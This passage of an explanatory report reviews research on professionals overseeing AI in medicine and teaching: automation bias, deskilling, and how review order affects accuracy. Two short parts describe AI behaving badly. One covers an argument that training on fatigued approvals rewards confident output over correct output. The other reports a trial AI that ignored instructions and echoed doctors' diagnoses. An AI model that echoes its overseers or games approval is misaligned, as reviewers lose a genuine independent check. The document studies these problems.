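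Second, they argue that once AI is reliably better, a human who can overrule it will lower its accuracy. They rely on the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. They expect the pattern to last because most studies find that people, especially experts, tend to reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate, and because doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. The same happened in chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of human and computer by 2017.

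The second step has weaker support than the first. The 2025 review found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, but the two may have done equally well. The essay also cites the first trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone far outscored the doctors who could consult it. But nobody asked those doctors to check GPT-4's answers, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a doctor reviews a finished AI diagnosis. RareLens also provides little evidence about this, because its doctors judged first.

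The essay's evidence has other limits, several of which are acknowledged in the essay. Most of it comes from simulated cases, and a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. The essay also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Two of its four authors have a commercial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. However, most of the models in these studies are now far behind the best ones, so the studies probably understate the case for AI.

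The American Medical Association opposes the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he also objected that many of the studies were simulations or didn't hide from the judges which answers came from AI, and that most patients struggle to explain their problem to a chatbot. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the prediction was about the next four years.

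Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, accepts more of the argument than the association does. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it well-chosen facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he thinks the essay neglects what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He compares them to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to residents. Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler answered that the comparison fails because keeping doormen around "doesn't cause deaths".

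The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI can get the facts from a patient. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which an AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that those laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms, and described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a bad one. They prefer a study of 461 real online visits, in which the AI questioned the patients itself. Doctors had access to the AI's recommendations when they then saw the patients, but gave worse recommendations than the AI had.

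That is better evidence than a simulation, but the study mostly covered simple respiratory and urinary complaints, according to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which appears to discuss the same study. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and the doctors who judged the answers knew too much about where each came from. Even when a recommendation is available, a busy doctor may not read it.

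*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* raises a different objection. Hospitals have spent decades measuring steps such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, and have learned that improving these steps doesn't always improve patients' health. Ranji's example is the trial of AI Consult in Kenya, where records improved without a clear fall in treatment failures. If so, scores alone can't prove that AI gives better care, or that doctors do harm when their changes lower the scores. Only trials that follow patients can show which arrangement is safer.

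The physician Vinay Prasad finds the essay's central claim entirely possible, despite the angry response from colleagues. The claim is conditional, and its condition already holds for some tasks. A hospital can't conclude from it that its own reviewers do harm until it has measured which errors they correct and which they introduce.

### A weaker judge who knows something extra

A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its decisions by intervening rarely, and only with information the AI doesn't have. Suppose the marking AI is wrong on 5% of essays, and a less accurate teacher overrules it only when they recognise material from class. The teacher corrects 15% of the AI's errors and changes one correct mark in 1,000 to a wrong one, which brings the final error rate down to 4.3%. At these rates, the teacher would improve the marking as long as the AI's error rate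 stayed above about 0.7%.

The best test of whether professionals manage this comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. They varied what each radiologist saw: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's estimates of the probability of disease, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

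The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' view on average. A cough, for instance, makes a cloudy patch on the X-ray more likely to be pneumonia, and without one cancer becomes more likely. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and a calculation that combined both sources in the best way would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

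Yet showing radiologists the AI's estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their own estimates moved towards the AI's by 18%. The advice improved accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, but reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

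To illustrate the second mistake, suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts this patient's chance at 40%. The AI also gives 40%. If its estimate is based only on the same shadow, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 40%. But a radiologist who takes the AI's estimate for new evidence will think there are two separate signs, each enough to raise the chance from 20% to 40%, and will end up at 64%. Giving the AI too little weight makes the increase smaller, but the estimate should not rise at all.

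An AI's explanation may not fix this, because a convincing description of the shadow could make it feel even more like a second piece of evidence. Knowing what the AI had seen would help more, as it would for a teacher checking a marking AI that has no lesson records.

Because of these mistakes, the best policy in the experiment usually gave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see the AI's estimate. When a missed disease cost less than $100, the AI decided almost every case. When it cost a great deal, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have given many more cases to a radiologist with AI advice.

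This AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave only probabilities, and the researchers leave open whether the result applies to generative AI. The radiologists saw 50 examples beforehand and got no long-term practice with feedback, so a hospital that showed its staff where they had wrongly overruled the AI might do better. Even without such practice, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's help.

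### What accuracy scores leave out

Many experiments withhold the information that makes a professional useful. In the chest X-ray study in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), the radiologists saw only the image, so the researchers treat the human contribution they measured as a minimum. An experiment that asks teachers to check marks on strangers' essays has the same defect, because the teachers don't know what happened in the students' lessons.

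Experiments can also make human judgement look better than it is in practice. Participants know they are being watched, and they rarely have a waiting room full of patients or a large pile of essays left to mark. Professionals at work know more about the case than participants do, but may have less time to use that knowledge.

Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Judging by their recommendations, the radiologists considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed disease. If a reviewer's corrections all rescue missed diseases and their new errors are all false alarms, each correction counts twice as much as each new error. With the rates from the teacher example, the break-even point falls from 7% to 3.6%. But if the AI's errors are false alarms and the reviewer sometimes dismisses a real disease, each correction counts half as much as each new error,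 and the break-even point rises to 13%. A reviewer may therefore be worth keeping for one kind of AI error but not for another.

Some professional work can't be judged by accuracy alone. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that the doctors Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman acknowledge that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that people must still weigh a patient's circumstances and decide which risks to accept. A 90-year-old who wants above all to stay at home may reasonably refuse an operation that the guidelines recommend. If the AI proposes the operation and the doctor removes it from the plan, a study that scores plans against the guidelines will count the doctor's change as an error.

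An AI could also ask patients what they want, and doctors sometimes guess this wrongly. A fairer study would have properly informed patients choose between the AI's plan and the doctor's revision without knowing which was which.

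## Do professionals notice when the AI is wrong?

To correct an AI's error, a reviewer has to notice it and then be willing to overrule the AI. A wrong mark left unchanged in a gradebook doesn't show which step failed. An experiment in Greece isolated the second step by making the errors very easy to see.

### A wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 working teachers each marked a student's exercise in their own subject. Before marking, they saw a checklist showing which of the five answers were right and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. For about half the teachers, four answers were right, so the work deserved 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was right, so the work deserved 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The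 survey attributed the suggested mark at random to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off, while one who followed the checklist had no error. The averages fell in between.

| Suggested mark | Average error left, "colleague" label | Average error left, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
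| Too lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The raw figures for harsh marks differ by 14%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as age, education and usual leniency, the remaining unfairness was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger under the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). For lenient marks they found no difference between the labels, but the estimate is imprecise, ranging from 0.63 points smaller to 0.41 points larger. A combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, which is a firmer finding than the claim that the label makes no difference to lenient marks.

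The averages don't show how many teachers accepted the harsh mark. If each teacher either corrected it fully or left it at 5, about 46 in 100 left it alone when it was labelled as a "colleague's", and another 7 to 10 did so when it was labelled as the AI's. Much of the failure to correct the mark came from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, whoever supplied it.

Teachers left even larger errors in marks that were too lenient. Silicon Canals suggests that this is because they tended to raise marks, which moves a 5 closer to a correct mark of 8 but further from a correct mark of 2. Lenient errors also lack the safeguard of student complaints, since a student who gets 5 for work worth 2 has no reason to object. The student in the First World War example, who got 12 for an essay worth 14, might complain.

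The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who rated themselves as good with technology. Among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could be due to chance. The ranges for some of these groups overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that confident users of technology make worse reviewers, but schools shouldn't assume they make better ones.

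The researchers think teachers take harshness as a sign of ability. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. After marking, the teachers rated the supposed source of the 5 on its ability, fairness, good intent and responsibility, and on how well they understood its reasons. In the statistical analysis, perceived ability explained the largest part of the label's effect on harsh marks, followed by responsibility.

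This explanation is still a hypothesis. The teachers gave their ratings after marking, and someone who has just let a mark stand has a motive to think well of its source. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague for both harsh and lenient marks, though the gap was smaller for harsh marks. If teachers thought a colleague more able, it is hard to see why the AI's ability would make them defer to it more.

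On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, scoring −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this distrust had not made them more vigilant. A teacher can doubt AI marking in general and still not know which marks to change.

Each teacher marked one exercise in a short survey, with no real student waiting for the result. Because teachers had a checklist, the experiment tested their willingness to overrule a mark much more than their ability to find an error. They would probably miss more errors in real essays, which come without a checklist, but they would also know the student and have to defend the mark, which might make them more careful. Seeing a problem did not always lead to action at Penda's clinics in Kenya either, where clinicians had to acknowledge red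 alerts but often did not follow sound advice.

### When the AI cites its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology study in which physicians had to find the AI's errors themselves. The researchers built a system called CORA that searches guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own answer.

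When the physicians reconsidered their answers with CORA's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time, because no group reconsidered without CORA.

Average accuracy mixes two kinds of behaviour, so Chanda and colleagues measured them separately:

- **Adopting correct advice:** of the cases in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer. The technical name is relative AI reliance.
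- **Resisting incorrect advice:** of the cases in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the share in which the physician kept their own answer. The technical name is relative self-reliance.

A perfect user of AI would score 100% on both. The physicians scored 64% and 65%, but these scores varied sharply with their opinion of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
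|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong and its citations looked irrelevant, the physicians almost always kept their correct answer. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their correct one in 15 of 23 cases. A passage about the right disease or drug can easily look like proof of a wrong answer, even though no source could have proved it.

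The fall from 92% to 35% rests on only 48 decisions. The 95% range is 79% to 100% for the first figure and 17% to 53% for the second, so the difference is large even where the ranges are closest, but its exact size is uncertain. The study also relied on the physicians' own ratings of the citations rather than assigning good and bad citations at random. A physician who was already losing confidence in their answer may have been more inclined to see the citations as supporting CORA's answer. To measure the effect of the citations alone, researchers would have to vary them while keeping CORA's answer the same.

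Trusting a supportive citation was also reasonable. When the citations seemed supportive and only one of the two, physician or CORA, was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases. Even without supportive citations, CORA was right in 50 of 75 such disagreements. By strongly resisting CORA in those cases, the physicians kept 23 right answers but also 33 wrong ones they could have corrected.

The correction and spoiling rates can also be calculated from the published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician's final answer was right in 31 of them, a correction rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physician's final answer was wrong in 67 of them, a spoiling rate of 10%. Overall, the physicians' final answers were right in 82.6% of decisions, compared with 87.5% for CORA's own answers.

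The 65% rate for resisting incorrect advice counts only cases in which the physician already had the right answer, so the correction rate is much lower. In 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician had been wrong too, and none of those answers ended up right. A second opinion from an AI can't alert doctors to an error that it repeats. A hospital that measures only how often doctors keep their right answers will therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors they catch.

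### How much experience helps

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experienced radiologists were harder to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion, and saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

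| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, radiologists at all three experience levels were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The setting was artificial, with far more wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures show how radiologists respond to errors, not how often errors would harm patients.

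*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern in a smaller study. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers called the false-alarm scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Each of these groups had only three people, so one unusually steady expert could account for much of the difference.

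The Greek results fit this pattern only in part. Younger teachers deferred more to harsh AI marks, but so did teachers with more education.

Experts can also go wrong in the other direction. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise, unlike "good job", names something specific the student did and connects it to effort. An AI labelled each example as effective or not and was right 80% of the time. These were the results when participants saw the AI's label without an explanation.

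| | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tutors | 34.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| Other participants | 24.5% | 13.4% | 74.2% |

The first two columns are the correction and spoiling rates. The tutors corrected more of the AI's errors than the other participants did, but they also spoiled more of its right answers. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors' overall accuracy was lower. The tutors were 1.7 times as likely to depart from a wrong label as from a right one, and the other participants were 1.8 times as likely. So the tutors disagreed with the AI more often but were no better at choosing when to disagree.

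These tutors may not have been experts at this task. Their average age was 22, and without the AI they scored 69.6%, compared with 71.4% for the others. The study is therefore better evidence about people who think of themselves as trained than about people who judge better. Under-reliance of this kind could still be common in schools, where a teacher may be excellent in the classroom but no better than anyone else at spotting a particular type of marking error.

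The study also shows why counting wrong answers can exaggerate over-reliance. When tutors saw the AI's label, they were wrong on 66% of the items that the AI got wrong. But tutors working alone were wrong on 52% of such items, because items that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for people too. The AI's wrong labels therefore account for about 14 of the 66 percentage points, and for about 22 of 76 among the other participants.

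### Whether explanations expose errors

In the tutor study, written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Tutors' error rate on items the AI got wrong rose from 66% with the label alone to 75% with reasons, while their error rate on items it got right fell from 21% to 16%. The study also tested highlighting the words in the example that the AI identified as important, which had no clear effect on reliance. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both slowed people down. Tutors spent about 10 seconds on each example with written reasons and 6 with only the label.

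A larger radiology experiment had a more hopeful result, at least at first sight. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

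| Output | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists judge whether the AI is right.

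The figures for wrong diagnoses support that conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The reasoning format also made the AI more accurate, so radiologists in that group received better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. Another analysis, which adjusted for the AI's correctness, still favoured the reasoning format.

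With step-by-step reasoning, the AI was wrong on only four of the 20 cases, too few to say much about how people detect errors. The clearest advantage was that radiologists accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when they saw the reasoning. Explanations may therefore help people accept correct answers more than they help them notice wrong ones. If so, they improve results most when the AI is usually right, and give little help to a reviewer who is supposed to catch its remaining errors.

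The list of five was meant to keep radiologists from settling on one diagnosis too early, which is why doctors routinely compare several. Yet radiologists who saw the list were the most likely to follow a wrong first suggestion. The researchers think a list of named options can look complete and discourage people from considering anything outside it. A teacher who reads five AI comments on an essay might likewise assume the essay has no other problems.

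An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can compare it with something the AI didn't produce. If the marking AI writes that the evidence is weak, the teacher may just agree. If it writes that the essay gives no source for the letter, the teacher can remember that the class read the letter last week. CORA's citations seemed to offer this kind of check, but a textbook passage helps only if the reader asks whether it proves this answer, not just whether it is on the right subject.

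### Whether the ability lasts

Most of these experiments took under an hour, and nobody in them had been reviewing AI output for years. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that takes longer to appear, which she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the people who supervise it practise less and know less about what is going on at any moment. But they still have to step in when the machine fails, and it tends to fail in the unusual cases that demand the most skill.

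According to this argument, a teacher who stops marking essays would find it harder to recognise a bad mark, while the AI's remaining errors became rarer and less obvious. Two claims need testing: that people lose their unaided skill after using AI, and that this loss makes them worse at catching the AI's errors. Researchers have begun to measure the loss of skill, but its effect on catching errors is mostly inferred.

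The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen, then had it on for some days and off for others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

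Before the AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. One careless doctor is therefore an unlikely cause, but a heavier workload could have affected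 most of them.

The reported fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. This might be because good doctors have more skill to lose. Chance would also tend to produce this pattern, because a centre that does unusually well for three months will tend to do less well in the next three.

The study found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per patient in both periods, but these are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest change. The measured decline was in how often doctors found any adenoma at all, so it would be wrong to say that they missed more cancers.

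### What happened after the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and adenomas are one type.

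| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the less experienced doctors, the difference between 31.9% and 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

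The trial could have missed a decline in detection. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range for the odds of finding a polyp afterwards runs from 0.76 to 1.12 times the odds before. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as much as in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, including one who did only 14.

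Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days throughout the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors had been practising for an average of almost 28 years, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have got used to the AI drawing boxes around growths, and searched the screen less actively when it was off.

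A habit of looking less carefully would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it could harm patients as much while it lasted. The distinction matters more for the remedy, since a doctor who has lost a skill needs retraining, while one who has stopped using it may only need regular work without the AI.

Neither study tested whether doctors noticed the AI's mistakes. A lower detection rate without AI indicates poorer oversight of AI only if detection and oversight depend on the same skill. They plausibly do when the AI misses a growth, because the doctor has to find it unaided. This is less clear when the AI flags a harmless fold, because the doctor only has to reject the false alarm.

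### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper reviews earlier research and has no new data.

One argument is that an agent produces plans, intermediate steps and requests for permission faster than a person can examine them, and users who have to approve one request after another stop reading closely. They then lose track of what the agent is doing and find it harder to recognise a real problem. Over time, they also practise the underlying work less and lose some of the knowledge they need to judge it.

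When training an AI, developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that it did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training on their approvals will make the AI's output more fluent and confident, whether or not it is right. Later users will then find its errors harder to notice, and their approvals will be even less reliable.

In the Greek experiment, teachers corrected overly harsh marks by less when they thought an AI had given them. If a developer treated every mark that a teacher left unchanged as correct, the system could learn to mark too harshly.

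The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people accept wrong output within a single session. The evidence for approval fatigue and loss of contact with the work comes largely from users' own reports and studies of programmers. For loss of skill, the paper cites deskilling research and a small set of early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study recorded what happened during the writing, so it does not show that the writers later became worse at judging essays. The paper presents the training loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet measured it in a working system.

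One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works, which takes more sustained attention. People do adapt to AI at work, but it is hard to tell whether they adapt well, as with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of an AI's findings.

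Some people accept that better explanations and records are necessary but doubt that they will solve the problem, because a tired person won't read a better explanation either. The experiments on citations and written reasons support this doubt, since people who read the material followed some wrong answers because of it.

The third objection is that well-trained AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such an AI, and that current laws and safety policies depend on oversight now. This answers the strongest version of the objection, but a weaker version remains, because a less capable overseer does less damage if the AI makes fewer serious errors. A school might accept some loss of teachers' marking skill in return for much more accurate marking, provided it no longer relied on teachers to catch the remaining errors.

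The thesis that reviewers lose their skill is also broader than the evidence for it. The loss probably depends on what the review involves. A teacher who reads each essay and writes down a mark before seeing the AI's is still practising the skill, while one who approves 120 marks from a list is not.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Bainbridge's argument applies differently to people who learn a job after the AI has arrived. An experienced teacher who reviews AI marks can draw on years of marking by hand, and even if some of that skill fades, practice may bring it back. A new teacher who has only approved the AI's marks has no earlier skill to recover. Even a long study of experienced staff can't detect this problem, because everyone in it learned the work before the AI arrived.

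The evidence from colonoscopy is mildly encouraging for beginners. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did not get measurably worse after the AI was removed, but they kept no clear benefit from it either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, the difference may reflect the individuals more than their training. The tool also suits learners because it points to a place on the screen and leaves them to examine it, whereas an AI that wrote the whole diagnosis would give them less to practise.

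Randomised trials of AI tutors give stronger evidence about learning, but their participants were students, not professionals. Access to a tutor lowered final grades in the university trial by Liu and colleagues, but raised test scores in the experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke. Using AI can therefore reduce or increase how much people learn, depending on the tool and how they use it. Neither result shows whether the students could later spot an AI's mistakes in the subject, as they would need to do when reviewing its work.

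## Which arrangements keep human oversight effective?

An organisation can do more to keep oversight effective by changing how the work is arranged than by telling reviewers to be careful, because many of the professionals who accepted wrong answers in experiments were presumably already trying to be accurate. It can change who judges first, which cases reach a person, how many cases each person gets, and what happens when someone objects.

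### Who judges first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may stay too close to it, and one possible remedy is to have the professional judge first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US doctors, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for joint diagnosis.

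One group of doctors gave the AI the case and read its suggestions before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. In both groups, the AI could also compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticise each one.

| How the doctors worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75% |
| Answered first, then saw the AI's view | 82% |
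| Saw the AI's view first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The same doctors averaged 75% on their first answers and 82% after seeing the AI's view. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since the 95% range runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, seeing the AI first was better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). This isn't surprising with an AI that outscores the doctors, since being drawn towards its answers will usually help. It does harm when the AI is wrong, and the doctors' average score doesn't show how they did in those cases.

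The trial also suggests that an AI consulted second may not give an independent opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the list the AI was meant to produce independently included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. When the AI went second, the doctors had written their diagnoses before seeing the AI's, so they can't have copied them. The AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers when forming its own view, but it seems to have used them anyway.

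An AI's second opinion can mislead people if they tell it their own opinion first. A teacher who tells the AI that an essay deserves 14, and gets 14 back, will feel more confident without having learned anything about whether the mark is right.

### Two independent judgements

In each order in this trial, one judgement could influence the other. An organisation can prevent this by having the professional and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, then comparing the two. Dual marking at Jisc comes close, because the AI writes its first draft before it receives the teacher's notes.

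Suppose a teacher and an AI each decide whether 1,000 essays pass. The teacher is wrong on 10% and the AI on 5%, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be wrong on only 5 essays and will disagree on 140, which someone can recheck. If the AI instead repeats the teacher's verdict on half of the essays, they will both be wrong on about 53, and their agreement will give no one a reason to recheck them.

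In practice, human and AI errors are usually related, because cases that are hard for an AI tend to be hard for people too. The benefit will therefore be smaller than in this example, but it still depends on the person and the AI making their judgements separately.

Breast screening offers a practical test, because many countries already have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Any scan with a high enough AI risk score went to a meeting of radiologists, even if the original readers had judged it normal. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests.

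In that arrangement, a group settles the disagreements. Much of the benefit may disappear if the professional who judged first settles them alone. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, gave doctors 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease and help from an AI called PULSE. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reconsidered them with PULSE's answers. Another three junior specialists and three trainees had its answers from the start. PULSE was right on 47 cases and wrong on 35. The following results, inferred from the published percentages, run from the lowest-scoring doctor to the highest.

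| | Judged first, then saw the AI's answer | Had the AI's answer from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall, of 82 cases | 39–46 | 37–51 |
| Right where the AI was wrong, of 35 | 0–3 | 3–14 |
| Wrong where the AI was right, of 47 | 4–10 | 6–20 |

The two ways of working were about equally accurate, but the doctors who judged first gave final answers closer to the AI's. Of the 35 cases the AI got wrong, none of them got more than three right. Huang and colleagues suggest that an AI's answer strongly influences doctors when they already have a diagnosis to compare it with. Because there were so few doctors, and different ones in each group, differences between individual doctors could explain much of this result. In the RareLens study of rare diseases, by contrast, doctors who judged first kept many of their own wrong answers even when the AI was right.

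Judging first therefore does not guarantee that people will give the right weight to what they see next. It does leave a record of the professional's own opinion, which an organisation can use to send serious disagreements to a third person. Estonia already does this in its school-leaving exam when two human markers give marks that are far apart.

### Judging first takes time

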